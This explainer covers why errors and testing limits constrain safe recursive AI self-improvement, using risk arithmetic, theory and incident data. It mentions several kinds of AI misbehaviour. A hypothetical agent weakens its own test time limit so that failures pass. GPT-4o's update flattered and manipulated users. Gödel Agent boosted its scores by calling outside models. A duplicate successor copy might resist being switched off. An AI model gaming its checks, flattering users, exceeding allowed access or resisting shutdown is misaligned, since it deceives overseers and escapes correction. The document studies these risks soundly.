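# Failure rates in self-modifying AI: how errors and testing limit safe self-improvement

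## What is the engineering objection to rapid self-improvement?

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems that improve AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in the mid-1960s. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, often dated to 1965, began with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes,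 hours or days and moderate if it lasts months or years, and that Bostrom thinks it highly likely to be one or the other.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises an inductive argument by the philosopher David Chalmers: if one system can produce a slightly more capable one, and if each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, then enough repetitions lead to superintelligence. The engineering objection is that this argument assumes every step succeeds, when some can fail. A system that changes itself can make itself worse, or can break whatever was doing the improving, and these failures add up over many changes. Keeping them rare takes testing, and testing takes time, which limits how fast the process can safely go.

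### The cycle, and three systems that run it

A self-modification is a lasting change that an AI system makes to its own code, prompts, tools, weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or training, or to the successor that replaces it. In each cycle of self-modification, a modified version, called the candidate, is proposed and tested against the version now running, called the incumbent. A rule or procedure called the acceptance gate determines which of the two is kept. A false acceptance occurs when the gate accepts a candidate that is not an improvement on the incumbent. Detection coverage is the share of harmful modifications that the developers catch before adoption.

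Very different systems fit this description, and the objection does not bear on them equally.

An agent can edit its own harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. An edit may be a few lines of text, and a person can see what changed by comparing the old and new files. Each cycle takes about as long as writing the edit and running some test tasks, so the agent can go through many cycles. Even so, some edits are riskier than others. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, thinks that writing new subprograms is probably safe for an AI, but that rewriting its core, the code that is always running, can crash it. In a harness, this is roughly the difference between adding a tool and rewriting the loop that calls the model.

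In another case, agents retrain a model by choosing the data, writing the training code and launching the run. This changes weights throughout the model, and nobody can read those changes the way they would read edits to a file. The main way to find out what the retrained model does is to run it.

The last case is a laboratory whose AI does much of the work of building its successor. Yampolskiy calls this mixed arrangement indirect self-improvement. In direct self-improvement, the system makes all the modifications itself. Turchin suggests treating the whole organisation as the self-improving system. His example is Google, which by 2018 had neural networks that designed other neural networks but still needed people for many of the steps. He adds that the speed of human thought limits any such process. The laboratory goes through few cycles, and each candidate differs from its predecessor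 in many ways at once.

### What can go wrong in a cycle

A regression is a modification that makes the system worse at something it did before. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. If the chess program is the candidate to replace the poker program, it has regressed at poker, and whether the gate should admit it depends on how much poker matters. He also claims that no change is strictly an improvement, because a gain in one area always brings a loss in another. That seems too strong for a change that makes a routine do the same job in less time, which he himself counts as an improvement. It is more plausible for a general-purpose system, where the tests cover only some of what the system is for.

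Most regressions are a nuisance, but a critical failure ends or corrupts the improvement process, or does irreversible harm. The usual historical example is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, report that a self-replicating rule killed it. A rule that is good at getting itself copied can crowd out useful rules. It is less clear whether Eurisko ended this way, since Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, says that the program "ran out of steam", which supports a different objection. Eurisko is therefore more useful as an illustration of a critical failure than as evidence of how often such failures happen.

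A silent failure is a fault that passes the tests and that people notice late or never. Suppose a coding agent shortens the time limit in its own test script and, as a side effect, tests that never finish now count as passes. No score falls, but every later candidate faces an easier test. Turchin and Denkenberger describe "sleeping" bugs, which the first programmers leave in by accident and which may appear only very late in a system's development. Rapid improvement makes such bugs harder to find because each version gets fewer runs or hours of use before it is replaced. A fault that appears once in a million runs will probably stay hidden in a version that lasts for ten thousand, and the next version may inherit it.

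These kinds overlap. The shortened time limit is silent when it is introduced, but becomes critical if it later lets through a candidate that wrecks the process.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the objection can be put more exactly:

1. *Each cycle can do harm.* A self-modification has some probability, p, of causing a critical failure.
2. *The chances compound.* A value of p that looks negligible for one cycle can become a large total probability over N cycles.
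3. *Lowering p takes testing.* Developers, or the system itself, must find harmful candidates before adopting them, and rare faults take many trials to find.
4. *Testing takes time.*

Therefore, if someone sets a risk budget δ, the total probability of failure they will accept over all the cycles, self-improvement above a certain speed will exceed that budget.

The conclusion limits only how fast self-improvement can safely go. A developer or an AI system could still go faster and take the risk. Showing that actual speed is also limited would require assuming either that whoever runs the process cares enough about the budget to keep to it, or that processes which ignore the budget break down early enough to slow the whole field. The two limits are easy to confuse, and a reader who does so will either take too much comfort from the objection or make too little use of it.

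A cycle can clearly do harm, at least where developers find improvements by trying them out. The other premises are more open to question. Compounding matters most when failures are permanent. If someone always notices a failure and can always return to an earlier version (rollback), a bad cycle only delays the process. Testing may not be the only way to lower p, since a proof that a change is harmless would also lower it, and p might fall on its own as the system becomes a better engineer. Running tests in parallel on many machines also takes less time than running them one after another. So the four premises are not yet enough to calculate a safe speed, and for some systems the limit might be too high to matter.

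An AI could try to limit the risk by making only small changes. Turchin distinguishes evolutionary self-improvement (learning, more hardware, new subroutines), which he considers predictable and safe for the AI, from revolutionary changes to its architecture, goals or main algorithm. He expects revolutionary changes to bring most of the gains in capability, and says each one needs time to prepare and test the new design. If he is right, an AI that makes only small changes gives up most of those gains. Even if small changes could eventually achieve the same gains, more of them would be needed. The number of changes, N, rises as the probability that each one fails, p, falls, so it isn't obvious in advance whether the total risk would be lower.

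The engineering objection concerns the damage that a bad change does and the time it takes to catch one. A better-known objection is that research has diminishing returns. Thorstad, who makes that objection, argues that good ideas become harder to find, so each advance takes more research than the last. Someone who thinks good ideas will always be easy to find can still accept the engineering objection.

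### Who has raised it

Yampolskiy compares the errors in self-improving software to the mutations that build up in a biological lineage. Errors that do not hurt performance are very hard to detect, so they pass from one generation to the next and build on each other until enough of them accumulate to make the system malfunction, misjudge the quality of its future versions, or break down altogether. Misjudgment is the worrying outcome because a system that merely malfunctions may still be caught by its next test, but one that can no longer judge its successors has no reliable test for any later version. Yampolskiy also reports a related difficulty from the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, which is that the structures at the top of a self-improving system direct everything else, and no higher module exists to assess a change to them.

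Yampolskiy makes this argument in a few sentences within a long list of obstacles. He shows how self-improvement could fail but not how likely that failure is, because he does not give the rates at which errors arise and the system finds and repairs them. Without both rates, nobody can say whether errors would accumulate or stay at a low level. A program that rewrites most of its code at each generation might remove old bugs about as fast as it adds new ones. When Yampolskiy was writing, he knew of no working software that improved itself recursively, so he had nothing to measure.

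Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) give the fullest treatment of the testing problem, in the co-authored version of *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*. They call testing the most time-consuming part of self-improvement, because the number of possible internal states of a program grows exponentially with the number of its variables. They infer that a more complex AI will need exponentially more testing for hidden faults, or else will collect more bugs at every stage and become unreliable. They are right about the number of states, but the inference about testing does not quite follow. Ordinary software already has far more states than anyone could test, and engineers release it after testing a tiny sample. The number of states rules out exhaustive testing, but it does not determine how quickly the necessary amount of testing grows, and they offer no data on that.

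Their chess example is more solid. Suppose a programmer believes that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better than the old one. According to the chess programmer Sergey Markov, whom they consulted, confirming this with high confidence takes more than 10,000 games between the two versions, and a match of about that length occupies a home computer for around a day. Exactly 10,000 games would be too few to confirm their example result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. If there are no draws, two equally strong programs would give the newer one a lead at least that big about one time in six. The chance of a lead in the same proportion falls below one in twenty only at about 27,000 games, or nearly three days on the same computer. Chess is also an easy case, with clear rules, a definite winner and a single skill to measure, and the match shows only that the new version is slightly better on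 average. Turchin and Denkenberger note that checking whether an infrequent failure really is infrequent may take thousands or millions of tests.

Turchin and Denkenberger also describe a risk in switching versions. A program that overwrites the code it is executing may crash, so it is safer to edit a copy. But the system then has to restart to become the copy, and they point out in their classification paper that it may lose control of its surroundings during the restart. Starting the copy on a second computer avoids this but leaves two systems of similar power, one of which has to be switched off and may resist. They want a way to stop the new version and return to the original if the new code is faulty. This halting risk looks serious for an AI that runs critical infrastructure with no outside operator. It is slight for an agent that edits its harness, since an operator can keep the old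 files and restart the program by hand.

Turchin and Denkenberger don't treat these difficulties as a barrier to very capable AI in either of their papers. In *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, they conclude that a mild form of superintelligence could come from many small optimisations combined with learning, without recursion. They mention a model in which the growth of an AI's power is balanced by the growth of the tests it needs, but don't develop it because its parameters are unknown. In the classification paper, they write that once a system has become too complex to test properly, either the difficulty limits its growth or the system chooses paths that are more likely to fail. They add that an AI in competition with other AIs will probably take the risk.

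## How does a small chance of failure per cycle add up?

A small chance of failure per cycle compounds over repeated cycles. In the simplest case, every cycle has the same probability p of a critical failure and no cycle affects the chances in another. The process then survives one cycle with probability 1 − p, and N cycles with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of surviving ten cycles is 90 per cent, and a hundred cycles 37 per cent. By the 69th cycle, the process is more likely to have failed than not.

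If the total risk over N cycles, 1 − (1 − p)^N, must stay at or below a small budget δ, then the chance of failure per cycle, p, can be at most about δ/N.

| Cycles (N) | Survival if p = 1% | Survival if p = 0.01% | Largest p within a 1% risk budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 37% | about 1 in 1 million |
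| 1 billion | effectively 0 | effectively 0 | about 1 in 100 billion (10^-11) |

A laboratory that builds ten successors can keep the total risk of a critical failure within 1 per cent if each successor carries a risk of one in a thousand. An agent that edits its harness ten thousand times needs a risk of one in a million per edit to stay within the same limit. This may still be easier to achieve, because most edits to a prompt or a tool could not cause a critical failure.

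The formula does not include time, so a hundred cycles carry the same total risk whether they run in an hour or over a decade, provided p is the same. Speed affects this risk only if it raises p, for instance because each candidate gets less testing.

Developers can partly choose what counts as one cycle, for example by splitting a large change into ten smaller ones. If each part carries a tenth of the original risk, the total risk stays the same. Splitting reduces the total risk when risk falls faster than size. If a change one tenth as large is a hundred times less likely to fail, ten of them together carry a tenth of the original risk. But splitting adds risk when adopting any change carries a fixed risk, such as the risk in restarting the system, because ten changes incur that risk ten times.

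### Risks that fall, and failures with a common cause

In a real process, p will vary from cycle to cycle. Let p1, p2, p3 and so on be the chance of failure in each cycle, given that the process has survived until then. The chance of surviving every cycle is (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…, and the total risk is at most the sum p1 + p2 + p3 + … . This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, so a developer who keeps the risk in each cycle to δ/N stays within the budget. Independence does affect whether such a strict allowance is necessary.

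If the chance of failure per cycle shrinks fast enough for the sum over all cycles to be finite, and no single cycle is certain to fail, the process has a positive chance of running forever without failing. For example, if the chance is 0.01 in the first cycle, 0.001 in the second, 0.0001 in the third and so on, the sum is 0.0111…, so the total risk stays under 1.2 per cent no matter how many cycles run.

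Failure can be certain in the long run even if the risk per cycle, p, keeps shrinking. If p is 1 per cent in the first cycle, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the system eventually fails. That may take a long time, since the chance of surviving a billion cycles is still about 81 per cent. The long-run odds are worse if p stops shrinking. If p drops steeply at first but never falls below one in a billion, because of hardware faults that no engineering can remove, the chance of surviving another billion cycles at that level is 37 per cent.

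As a system becomes a better engineer, it also becomes larger and harder to check, so p might not fall. The arithmetic doesn't show which effect is stronger.

Failures that share a cause compound less than independent ones. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the test suite has a serious blind spot, and that each cycle has a 10 per cent chance of critical failure if the blind spot exists and no chance otherwise. Before the first cycle, the developer's estimate of p is 1 per cent, as in the first example. Yet the chance of surviving a hundred cycles is 90 per cent instead of 37, because nearly all the risk depends on whether the blind spot exists. A long run without failure is then good evidence that it does not, at least if a failure would be obvious.

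Links between cycles can also raise the risk, as when a silent failure weakens the acceptance gate for later cycles. Suppose p is 0.01 per cent while the gate works, and each cycle has a 0.1 per cent chance of damaging the gate unnoticed, after which p is 1 per cent. If the gate never decayed, the process would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a thousand cycles. With the decay, the chance is about 37 per cent. A developer who measures p accurately early on can therefore be badly wrong to assume that it will stay the same.

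### The demand for a billion safe modifications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, had compounding in mind when he proposed that an AI should prove its modifications correct. In a 2005 comment, reproduced in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), he argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. "There are no independent sources of failure," he wrote. A proof can still rest on a bad axiom, but all its steps share that risk, so adding steps does not increase it.

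The forum post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a 2013 draft paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on tiling agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats. According to the post, no significant part of the total probability of catastrophe should arise separately at each modification. Tests of average performance are therefore unacceptable for any change that could be catastrophic, such as a change to the code that represents the system's goals.

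In the debate that followed on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, defenders of the approach wanted a billion successive self-modifications with no significant independent chance of critical failure. One of them imagined a human mind, running as software, that tries to make itself superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes, using careful but fallible human judgement to decide which are safe. She expected it to end up broken or with different values, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and stopped well short of a billion. The defenders argued that ordinary human reliability is no counterexample, because people do not make billions of successive changes to their own minds.

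This argument depends heavily on the defenders' assumption of a billion cycles. That assumption gives the table's allowed failure chance of 10^-11 per cycle, whereas a process that reached the same capability in a hundred cycles could allow one in ten thousand. A billion cycles makes sense for an AI that rewrites its own code line by line and treats each rewrite as a separate decision, but much less sense for a laboratory that trains a new model every few months.

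A critic asked why statistics could not provide the guarantee, since some statistical methods yield statements such as "the probability of a failure is at most 10^-100". The defenders answered that, for a problem with no special structure, establishing such a bound would take about 10^100 trials, and the trial conditions would have to match real use to the hundredth decimal place. The critic replied that far fewer samples can show, with the same confidence, that two averages differ by no more than 0.01.

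Both sides were right, because they were talking about different quantities, but the defenders had the stronger argument about critical failures. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a few million paired trials are enough to estimate the difference between two averages to within 0.01, with a chance of error below 10^-100. However, a reliable estimate of that difference is little evidence about rare disasters. A version that fails completely once in a thousand runs lowers its average score by at most 0.001, which is too little for this comparison to detect.

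But 10^-100 is much stricter than the argument needs. Another participant pointed out that no computer is that reliable, so even a program that checks proofs mechanically would miss the target. The defenders said they would accept a tiny failure probability from any technique whose assumptions were true. They doubted whether the assumptions behind a statistical guarantee would be true for a system that keeps changing, and this doubt also applies at 10^-11.

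Another participant objected that p need not be tiny in every cycle if it falls fast enough, and gave the sequence 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 as an example. A defender asked what would make p fall, and thought such a decline would take implausible amounts of time and outside help. In reply, the participant pointed to China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and later grew much more dependably. The comparison is weak for critical failures, because an economy can recover from a bad year, and steadier growth does not show that an irreversible collapse has become less likely.

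The critic also proposed a way to bound the risk over a long sequence without proofs, using a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Let R be a risk score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that an irreversible catastrophe has happened. If the system adopts only modifications that do not raise R in expectation, the expected value of R never exceeds its starting value. The probability that R has reached 1 is at most the expected value of R, so the chance of ever reaching catastrophe is at most the starting value. A system that begins at R = 0.01 has at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, however many cycles it runs.

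Under this rule, a system at R = 1 per cent may make a modification with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe only if success would bring R down to about 0.9 per cent. Each modification uses up part of what remains, so the chances of catastrophe over the whole sequence add up to no more than the original 1 per cent. The rule is a form of risk budget, with the advantage that the system can decide how to allocate it as it goes along.

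A participant who worked through the mathematics complained that it describes the goal without showing how to reach it. The critic found the new description helpful because it implies that a system should take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks by as much. That is sensible advice, but following it requires a reliable way to calculate R, and the guarantee no longer holds if the calculation is wrong. One defender did not see how testing could provide a reliable calculation, since results from one set of conditions may not hold under the next.

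### Would a rational agent let its goals drift?

In the calculations so far, a critical failure either happens in a cycle or does not. A system's goals could instead shift slightly with each modification, until it pursues something its developers never intended. A common argument is that a rational agent would prevent this, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve the agent's current ones. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves one version of this argument. It shows that an agent will not change its utility function (its numerical measure of how good each outcome is) if it judges modifications by its current utility function and modifies itself only for a definite gain.

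Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a more general model. At each step the agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that turns everything the agent has seen and done so far into an action, and an agent that picks its present policy again has not modified itself. They proved that a perfect maximiser loses nothing by having this freedom, since restoring its original policy at any later time would not change the expected value. This result requires the agent to foresee the effects of its modifications and judge them by its current utility function. Its utility function and beliefs must also depend on a modification only through its effects on the agent's behaviour.

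For an agent like that, the number of cycles doesn't matter, because the expected loss in each is zero. But no system that people could build in a complicated world is a perfect maximiser. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines how much of this result still holds when the agent is slightly imperfect. It compares an agent that chooses slightly worse actions than the best available with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little concern for the future. An agent's concern for the future depends on the discount factor, γ, a number below 1 that sets how much value one step later counts compared with value now.

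The damage from imperfect choices can grow exponentially over time. Suppose the agent's choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted value, measured at the start. A loss at step t is discounted by a factor of γ^(t−1), so a loss as large as ε/γ^(t−1) at that step still fits within ε. The only other limit is the total value available, which is 1/(1 − γ) if each step is worth at most 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that total is 100. The permitted loss is about 0.03 after a hundred steps, 1.5 after five hundred, and the full 100 after a little over nine hundred. Tětek and colleagues also construct a case that comes very close to this bound, so it can't be lowered by much.

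An agent that cares little about the distant future can adopt a successor that will behave terribly then, and by its own measure the mistake is tiny. People who care about the distant future, and who gave the agent a discount factor only to make its calculations manageable, would not consider the mistake tiny. This kind of failure doesn't require a random error, so it differs from the kind described by (1 − p)^N.

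The theorem also suggests that checking each new version before the agent adopts it would help. If every later version came within ε of the best it could do from its own position, the loss at any time would stay within ε by definition. Performance deteriorates because the agent adopts successors that miss this standard, so an acceptance gate that rejected them would stop the deterioration. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody outside the agent can correct it.

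Errors of knowledge can be serious from the start, but they do not get worse over time, because the agent keeps acting optimally by its own standards and has no reason to modify itself for the worse. In the same example, an error of 0.01 in the utility function, which runs from 0 to 1, reduces the value by at most 2 out of the 100. For an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs, the upper bound on the loss is 99.5. Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is at most twice the true worst case, so the worst-case loss is at least about half of the total value.

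These are worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself, and Tětek and colleagues say such an agent will not necessarily do this badly. Their theorem does not estimate p for any real system, but it does remove one reason to think p is zero, which is that a nearly rational agent would reliably protect its own goals.

### Eigen's error threshold

Errors compound when living things copy their genes, and the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the consequences in 1971. If a sequence has L letters and each has a probability u of being miscopied, a whole copy has no errors with probability (1 − u)^L. Suppose the fittest sequence, which biologists call the master sequence, reproduces s times as fast as its mutants. In the simplest version of the model, it can persist only if s(1 − u)^L is greater than 1, which limits L to about (ln s)/u.

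With u at 1 per cent and s at about 2.7, the limit is about 100 letters. At that length 37 per cent of the copies are free of errors, and 2.7 times 0.37 is about 1. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* cites the same limit for a 1 per cent error rate and notes that a gene of that length could do little, since it would encode only 33 amino acids. Greater fitness raises the limit only modestly, to about 230 letters for a master sequence that reproduces ten times as fast as its mutants. According to *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, a population beyond the threshold loses the master sequence and drifts among the other possible sequences.

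The limit leads to a circular problem that *Hypercycle* describes as Eigen's paradox. More accurate copying requires proteins, which require a longer genome, which in turn requires more accurate copying. A self-improving AI could face a similar problem if better testing required a larger test system, with faults of its own to find. *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity* treats selection as acting between generations on the combined effect of all the mutations in a genome. An acceptance gate similarly accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole.

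But the exponent in Eigen's formula counts letters within one copy, while N counts cycles over time. Below the threshold, the master sequence can persist indefinitely even though every generation contains faulty copies, because selection keeps removing them. Errors that occur at a steady rate therefore need not add up if something keeps removing them. A critical failure is different because it may leave no good copy to continue from. Eigen's numerical limit on length also does not carry over to self-modifying AI, because computers copy files almost perfectly and most errors would come from changes the AI makes on purpose.

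Even in biology, the threshold depends on how fitness varies from one sequence to another. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* criticises most of the literature for considering only a fitness landscape with a single peak, in which every mutant can still reproduce. It also distinguishes Eigen's threshold, which exists even in an infinitely large population, from Muller's ratchet, which operates only in finite ones. In Muller's ratchet, a population without sexual reproduction loses, by chance, the last of its members with the fewest harmful mutations, and cannot recombine the remaining genomes into one as good. A developer who keeps only the newest version of an AI is in much the same position as such a population with only one member.

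## How often do self-modifications fail in practice?

The values of p in the examples so far are invented. Researchers and companies have published some real failure rates, but for different events: runs that crashed, new versions that could no longer edit code, updates that a company had to withdraw, and bug fixes that added new bugs. Most are far higher than any p at which a system would be likely to survive a long sequence of modifications. None of them is the probability of a critical failure, though some are more informative about it than others.

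### Agents that edit their own code

Gödel Agent, an early example, is a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own code while it runs, including the code that does the rewriting. In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran it 100 times on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems in several languages. Each trial was a whole optimisation run rather than a single modification, and runs in their main experiments could last 30 iterations. The program terminated unexpectedly in 4 per cent of the trials. Its score dropped temporarily in 92 per cent, and in 14 per cent its final score was lower than its initial score.

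The program's improvement function calls itself at the end of each iteration, and the next iteration runs on whatever code is then in memory. If an edit breaks another part of the program, such as the routine that solves the mathematics problems, the program catches the error and passes the message to the next iteration, which can repair the damage. But if an edit breaks the improvement function, there is no next iteration, so nothing inside the program can repair it and all further improvement stops. According to Yin and colleagues, most of the terminations happened this way. De Garis had pointed out the same difficulty, that no higher module can assess a change to the top of a self-improving system.

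When Yin and colleagues removed the program's error handling, its final accuracy on MGSM fell from 64.2 to 49.4 per cent.

Four terminations in 100 trials are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. If every trial had lasted 30 iterations, 4 per cent per trial would come to about 0.14 per cent per iteration. At that rate, a process that nobody restarts would have an even chance of stopping within about 510 iterations. Language models have become much better at coding since 2024, so a newer version of the program might crash less often, but any program that can edit its own improvement loop can still break it.

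*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports how often single modifications succeed. Its system starts with one coding agent, a harness around a language model, and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. In each iteration, an agent from the archive rewrites its own code to produce a new agent, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. The new agent enters the archive only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. In a run of 80 iterations on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software, 51.3 per cent of the new agents, or about 41 of the 80, could still edit code.

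So nearly half of the modifications would have ended the process if each new agent had replaced its parent. None did, because the parent stayed in the archive. The agents also had no access to the code that chose parents and maintained the archive, so they could not make the kind of edit that stopped Gödel Agent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, and in both only 32.5 per cent of the new agents could still edit code. In one version the original agent made every modification, so the editor never improved. The other version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that still worked. The share of tasks it solved rose only from 20 to 23 per cent, while the full system reached 50 per cent, so the agents doing its editing were also about as weak as the original.

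The share of broken agents was 67.5 per cent in the reduced versions and 48.7 per cent in the full system, whose agents did improve. This fits the idea that p falls as a system becomes a better engineer, but the evidence is thin because each percentage seems to come from a single run. The drop is also small, given that a sequence of ten thousand modifications might need a failure rate of one in a million.

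An agent that can still edit code may be worse than its parent in other ways. Two ancestors of the best agent in the SWE-bench run, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a rule that rejected every drop in score would have ended that lineage. When Zhang and colleagues changed the system so that it always modified the highest-scoring agent, it solved only 39.7 per cent of the tasks. Developers therefore have a reason to allow some regressions, at least in a sandbox, and a high regression rate does not necessarily indicate harm.

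What counts as a failure also depends on the agent's design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later coding agents for which failure is harder to define. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descent is, so it can favour a weak agent with strong descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so a faulty tool can do damage immediately.

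Scores can also rise for reasons a developer would not want. Without restrictions, Gödel Agent did much better on all four benchmarks, mainly because it called more powerful models, such as GPT-4o, to help with some tasks. Yin and colleagues treat this as a sign of the agent's potential. A developer who was paying for the calls, or who wanted to keep the agent away from outside systems, might call it a failure.

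### Updates that passed their tests

Companies that run large models modify them often, and sometimes have to withdraw a change that had passed their checks. People planned and approved the changes below, so these changes aren't strictly self-modifications. They are still useful evidence because they went through much more elaborate acceptance gates than the research agents used.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been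 holding sycophancy in check, and testing each change separately could not have revealed this.

The combined update did well on most of OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

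OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The company detected the problem quickly partly because so many people were using the new version.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published accounts of six faulty changes. Three of them, from the spring of 2026, affected its programming agent Claude Code, and they are close to the edits that an agent might make to its own harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives a different explanation for each:

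- Engineers reduced the default amount of reasoning because users had complained of long delays. Internal tests had already shown a slight loss of intelligence. The tests worked in this case, and the mistake was to think that users would accept the loss.
- Engineers wanted to clear old reasoning, once, from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude went on working while it forgot why it had chosen to do what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of tests and trial use by staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.
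- Engineers added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the later investigation they ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of these showed a 3 per cent drop.

Users noticed the decline early. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began to investigate in early March, but at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

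The other three faults were in the infrastructure that runs the models. From 5 August 2025 a routing error sent 0.8 per cent of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how the servers shared their load. The change was harmless in itself, but it made the routing error much worse, and two days later the error affected 16 per cent of that model's requests in the worst hour.

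Another of these faults came from a repair. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that engineers had written a workaround in December 2024 for a bug in the way Claude selects its next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed to be the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed users to a deeper bug that the workaround had also been hiding. The remaining fault was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

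Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Any system that corrects most of its own mistakes will keep scoring well for longer as faults build up, which makes the faults harder to detect by testing.

| Change or fault | Start | Reversal or fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 28 April (rollback began) | 4 |
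| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Bug in word selection | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (first model affected) | 9 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning lost after idle periods | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

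The median delay is nine days. A laboratory that replaces its model every few months would find such a fault while the same version was still in use. An agent that adopted one modification an hour would have built more than 200 further versions on top of the faulty one. Its developers could still restore the earlier version, but they would have to discard or recheck all the work done since.

These seven cases don't give a failure rate, because the companies do not say how many changes they made without trouble. OpenAI came closest to giving a total when it said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching the model a year earlier. One withdrawal in five or six updates is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 60 per cent. The list also leaves out faults nobody has noticed and changes that companies stopped before release.

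Anthropic's account contains one sign that detection can improve. Engineers asked two Claude models to review the change that caused the lost reasoning, along with the surrounding code. The newer model, Opus 4.7, found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. But this was a single bug that the engineers already knew about, and the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms.

### How often people break software while repairing it

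Human programmers provide a baseline because they also introduce faults when they modify a working system. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, that roughly 7 per cent of all defect repairs contain a new defect. He says the figure has exceeded 20 per cent in very complex and badly structured programs.

Experienced teams also make faulty modifications. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), a different group from the one that built Gödel Agent, studied incorrect fixes and the human reasons behind them in four large operating systems: Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system developed over twelve years. They point out that a faulty fix can add to the damage that the original bug did to users.

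A faulty fix needs another fix, which may also be faulty. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, examine sequences in which the repair of one regression causes another. If every repair has a 7 per cent chance of adding one new bug, and someone always finds and repairs the new bug, each original bug takes about 1.08 repairs on average, or 1.25 if the chance is 20 per cent. The expected number of repairs would be infinite only if each repair added at least one new bug on average.

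Yampolskiy worried that errors would accumulate from one generation to the next. At these rates, errors that people notice would not accumulate, but the calculation does not cover bugs that nobody finds.

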